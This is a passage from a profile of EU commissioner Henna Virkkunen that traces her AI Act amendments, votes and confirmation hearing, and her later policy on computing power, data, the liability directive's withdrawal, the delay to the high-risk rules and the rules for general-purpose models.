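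- On software that allocates work, she limited the high-risk category to systems that do so on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits. The final Act has this limit, which the Council also wanted.

### How she voted

Virkkunen did not vote on either committee's opinion, and she is not on either list of members present for the final vote. ITRE adopted its opinion on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to two, and TRAN adopted its own on 12 July by 37 to one, with four abstentions. All the EPP members who took part voted in favour. She was not a member of the two lead committees, so she had no vote there in May 2023.

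In the plenary vote of 14 June 2023, the EPP tried and failed to restore some exceptions to a ban on real-time facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. The Commission had proposed to ban the police from using these systems except to find victims such as missing children, prevent imminent threats or locate suspects in serious crimes. Parliament's position removed all three exceptions and extended the ban beyond the police. The final Act allows police use for similar purposes, under tighter conditions.

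None of Virkkunen's 37 texts concerned the article on banned uses, so they don't show her view of it. Her group's position makes it plausible that she supported the exceptions, but does not show how she voted. She very probably backed the Act in the final vote on 13 March 2024, since her group supported it almost unanimously.

### Loss of control and catastrophic risk

Virkkunen's amendments do not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The closest is her exception to the stop button, which would have reduced human control. The proposal she was amending in early 2022 did not deal directly with such risks either. The amendments do not show whether she raised these risks in speeches or articles. Her speech in the June 2023 plenary debate would be a better place to look, because by then Parliament was proposing safety duties for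 foundation models.

The final Act addresses these risks. Its recitals on the most powerful general-purpose models mention that such models could be hard to control or could help people make weapons, and makers must assess both dangers as part of their duty to assess systemic risks. Under her Article 52a, makers would have had no such duty unless they put their models to a regulated use themselves. She took this position before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If she voted with her group in 2024, she accepted the duty she had tried to rule out.

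## How much of this record carried over into her work as commissioner?

Virkkunen was still an MEP when Parliament considered her nomination as commissioner in the autumn of 2024, so she had to persuade her own colleagues. Like every nominee, she answered written questions and then appeared at a public hearing.

By then she already had her mission letter, which the European Commission (2024) had issued on 17 September. In it, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked her to give AI start-ups access to supercomputers, propose a law to expand cloud computing and write a data strategy. She was also to help cut companies' reporting duties by at least 25 per cent, or 35 per cent for small and medium-sized ones. The idea for the cloud law came from a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker.

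Von der Leyen may have picked Virkkunen because their views were similar, but she would probably have given much the same instructions to anyone else in the post. The similarities between Virkkunen's record and her programme as commissioner are therefore weaker evidence of her influence than they seem.

### Seeking the post

Some of the wording in Virkkunen's written answers comes directly from von der Leyen's letter. In the European Parliament's *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate Henna Virkkunen*, she promised "timely and predictable implementation" of the AI Act, a phrase von der Leyen had used about digital law in general. Von der Leyen had also invited her to contact her future departments to prepare for the hearing, so officials may have drafted parts of the answers.

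Other passages are closer to her positions as an MEP. She wrote that the Commission should always ask whether better enforcement of existing rules would achieve the same result as a new law, which was roughly her position on platforms in 2017. When asked how she would reconcile innovation with safety, she said there was no contradiction and mentioned the AI Act's exceptions for research and its regulatory sandboxes, both of which she had tried to widen in 2022.

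At her hearing on 12 November, Virkkunen introduced herself as "the Parliament's ITRE rapporteur on DSA" and promised to apply that law fully, according to the European Parliament's full transcript, *Confirmation Hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024). Her description is accurate, but it could mislead a listener who didn't know that ITRE only gave an opinion. Christel Schaldemose, who had led Parliament's work on the law, recalled at the hearing that they had negotiated it together. Virkkunen's opinion had mostly been about sparing small companies, but at the hearing she used it to support a promise of strict enforcement against large ones.

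She said she would make sure that the AI Act was "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation". Most of her answers on the Act explained what was in it. She said that programs that decide on jobs, places in education or bank loans must meet higher standards and be assessed before they reach the market. She acknowledged that some systems had discriminated against people, but said the Act now dealt with such risks. She wanted public services to take up AI "without fear".

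Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, asked her how she would keep existing foundation models from stifling European innovation, and what she would do if governments used the Act's national security exemption to search databases of faces scraped from the internet. She did not answer the first question. On the second, she promised to monitor the member states closely. She mentioned general-purpose AI only in a reply about copyright, where she said that its makers must respect authors' refusal to have their work mined for data. She added that nobody should make a business out of other people's work without paying for it, which fits her earlier questions on behalf of the film industry.

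Nobody asked about AI liability or her attempt to keep general-purpose AI largely outside the Act. She did not discuss the danger of losing control of advanced AI in either the hearing or the written answers. She came closest when she wrote that she would seek binding international agreements on "meaningful human control" over the critical functions of weapons. This is stricter than her 2022 exception to the stop button, but the AI Act does not cover military systems, and the question she was answering already contained the phrase.

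### How MEPs and campaigners judged her

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, was impressed to see a candidate "who really knows tech". Svenja Hahn, who had worked on the AI Act for the liberals, complained that Virkkunen had been "very vague" about cutting bureaucracy. Hahn asked how she would measure the cuts and whether she would remove two rules for every new one. Virkkunen promised to have her staff list every reporting duty in digital law, starting on her first day, and to return to Parliament with a review after a year. She did not say whether she would remove two rules for every new one, even when Hahn asked again.

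A year earlier, Virkkunen had asked the Commission to set targets for cutting telecoms rules, but she did not seem very committed to the ones she now had. She told another MEP that the cuts were supposed to be 20 per cent, and more than 30 per cent for smaller companies, both below the figures in the letter.

Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment* reported that she seemed to have made a good impression on her former colleagues at her hearing but had not gone into depth on many contentious issues. Budka and Cavazzini (2024), the chairs of the two committees in charge, wrote that on 20 November group coordinators representing at least two thirds of the members had found her qualified. This came eight days after the hearing because the political groups had delayed their decisions on several vice-presidents while they bargained. Agence Europe's *European Parliament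 committees endorse tripartite political agreement* links the approvals to a deal on the whole Commission, so they are weak evidence of what MEPs thought of her answers.

Digital-rights groups disagreed about her. In *New European Commission confirmed* (2024), EDRi said her talk of "red tape" threatened enforcement of the DSA and the AI Act, and accused her of blaming data protection law for holding back innovation. The second charge goes too far, because in the European Parliament's transcript she takes seriously the complaint that Europe overregulates but puts data protection at the heart of Europe's digital rules. EDRi was right that she had avoided a question about encryption. In a live comment thread, *To our horror, a far-right MEP asked Henna Virkkunen*, the network also objected that she treated the AI Act as a sufficient safeguard and ignored its gaps, which fairly describes her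 answer on public services.

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, was more positive in its *European Commissioners-designate hearings wrap-up*. It saw "a serious commitment" in her statement that the DSA enforcement team would grow from about 100 people to 200 by the end of 2025. She had also told Schaldemose that she would propose stronger rules if the existing ones turned out to have loopholes.

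### Data and computing power

In her article for *The European Files*, Virkkunen had called for investment, skills and freer circulation of data. The AI Continent Action Plan, which she presented on 9 April 2025, covers all three. It also has a large section on computing power. The Commission wanted at least 13 "AI factories", where start-ups and researchers can use public supercomputers, and up to five much larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It planned a Cloud and AI Development Act to help at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

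The plan is the closest match between her record and her work as commissioner, but computing power was not one of the three needs she had named as an MEP. Von der Leyen's letter included it, and work on the AI factories had begun before Virkkunen became commissioner. She had promised to launch at least five factories in her first 100 days. Consortia had already submitted seven proposals by the time of the hearing, and the EU's supercomputing body selected seven sites on 10 December, nine days after she took office.

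She may even have had doubts about this kind of policy. At the hearing, Jussi Saramo, a Finnish left-wing MEP, asked her how Europe could become technologically independent. She replied in Finnish that she was not much in favour of politicians choosing which technologies to invest in, but that in certain critical areas, naming advanced chips and AI, Europe now had no alternative to building its own capacity. She seems to have moved some way towards the Commission's position on public investment, or at least to have accepted such investment as an exception.

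Her interest in data was older and more clearly her own. The EU had just passed the two laws she had expected to help, but she told MEPs that most of Europe's industrial data still went unused and that the Commission had to find out why. In November 2025 the Commission published a data strategy and proposed to merge the Data Governance Act into the Data Act. Industry had not sought all of this, and after the hearing the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2024) had asked whether Europe really needed another data strategy.

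The Commission also proposed to state in data protection law that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, if this does not override people's rights. This resembles Virkkunen's 2022 amendment on reusing personal data in sandboxes, and she probably welcomed it, but it is not a revival of that amendment. Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, is responsible for data protection law, and the EU's data protection authorities had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could sometimes justify such training.

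### Regulatory burden

Her programme included a good deal of new law. When she returned to ITRE as commissioner in early 2025, Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen defends European technological competitiveness in face of criticism* remarked on the "rather long list" of acts that the Commission was planning. At the hearing, she had argued that rules can help innovation if they are not too bureaucratic, because companies that make large investments need legal certainty.

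The first big cut was a proposed directive, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had put forward in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. Normally the victim must prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the damage, which is hard when only the company knows how its system works. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had affected the system's output. This might have helped a job applicant whom a hiring program had unlawfully rejected.

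In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. DIGITALEUROPE had called for the withdrawal three months earlier, arguing that existing rules covered everything. Those rules do not cover quite everything. The EU's revised product liability law includes software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost job.

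Virkkunen defended the directive's withdrawal before the legal affairs committee a few hours after presenting the AI Continent plan. MEPs questioned her at length, and Agence Europe titled its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism from Committee on Legal Affairs*. Axel Voss, the directive's German rapporteur and an EPP member, was one of the decision's strongest critics.

Deadlock among governments and industry's opposition explain the directive's withdrawal at least as well as Virkkunen's own views do. The Commission takes such decisions collectively, and this proposal had come from its justice department. The withdrawal is consistent with her frequent warnings about burdens on companies, but it also means that liability rules will continue to differ between countries. In her first term as an MEP, she had asked whether the Commission planned to harmonise those rules across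 Europe.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, is more clearly in her line. Besides delaying the rules on high-risk systems, it was meant to:

- extend some of the AI Act's relief for small companies, such as simpler documentation, to firms with up to about 750 employees;
- relieve companies of a general duty to make sure that their staff understand AI, and have governments and the Commission encourage such training instead;
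- make it easier to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

Relief for smaller companies is the most consistent theme in Virkkunen's career, from the platforms report to the DSA. As an MEP she usually spoke of small and medium-sized companies. The omnibus also included slightly larger firms, known as small midcaps. That addition came from von der Leyen, who had asked her in the European Commission's letter to check within a year whether digital law suited "SMEs and small midcaps".

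Parliament adopted its position on the omnibus on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. MEPs accepted the delay but wanted fixed dates, and they added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The size of the majority shows that the omnibus had support beyond Virkkunen and the EPP.

### The delay

Under the original AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring programs were due to apply from 2 August 2026. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported that in September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed postponing them and stressed that technical standards must be ready and national authorities in place. Two months later, the Commission proposed a delay.

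Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. A company must make its system "accurate" and "robust", and a standard sets out how to test for that. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and many countries had not appointed the authorities meant to supervise the rules.

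Virkkunen had foreseen the problem. In her written answers of October 2024, she said there was "no time to lose" on standards and that she would look at how the Commission could deliver them, preferably within the existing system. In June 2025, she told ministers that she did not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late. Her September statement therefore looks more like a last attempt to hold the date and put pressure on the people writing the standards than a firm promise.

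The Commission's proposal tied the start date to when the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for systems like hiring programs. This followed her condition closely. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and set fixed dates instead. The rules for systems like hiring programs now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

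The late standards are a good reason for some delay, but the Commission also faced other pressure. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules, and France and Germany wanted an extra year. These demands probably affected the length of the delay, and perhaps how readily the Commission gave up on the original date. Together with the late standards, they can explain the delay without reference to Virkkunen's record as an MEP.

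The delay is also hard to reconcile with her promise of "predictable" implementation. Companies had to keep preparing for August 2026 while lawmakers negotiated over whether that deadline would still apply, and those that prepared early spent money sooner than necessary. People affected by high-risk systems will wait 16 months longer for the protection she described to MEPs at her hearing.

### General-purpose AI

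Virkkunen is now in charge of rules that her 2022 amendment would have prevented. These rules for makers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them since 2 August 2026. It does this through its AI Office, which had 70 staff at the time of her hearing and which she expected to have 130 the following year.

In July 2025, under Virkkunen, the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter for the most powerful models lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and help in making weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

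The omnibus left the main duties on model makers in place, although she could have used it to revisit them, since the Commission was already amending the AI Act. It also proposed to give the AI Office more power by letting it supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Her job explains much of the change in her position since 2022. The Commission has to enforce the law, whatever a commissioner once proposed, and by 2025 the technology was far more powerful than when she signed the amendment. She probably took the clause from the Slovenian presidency, so it may never have been a strong conviction. Central supervision also fits her concerns, because a company then deals with one authority in Brussels instead of up to 27 national ones.
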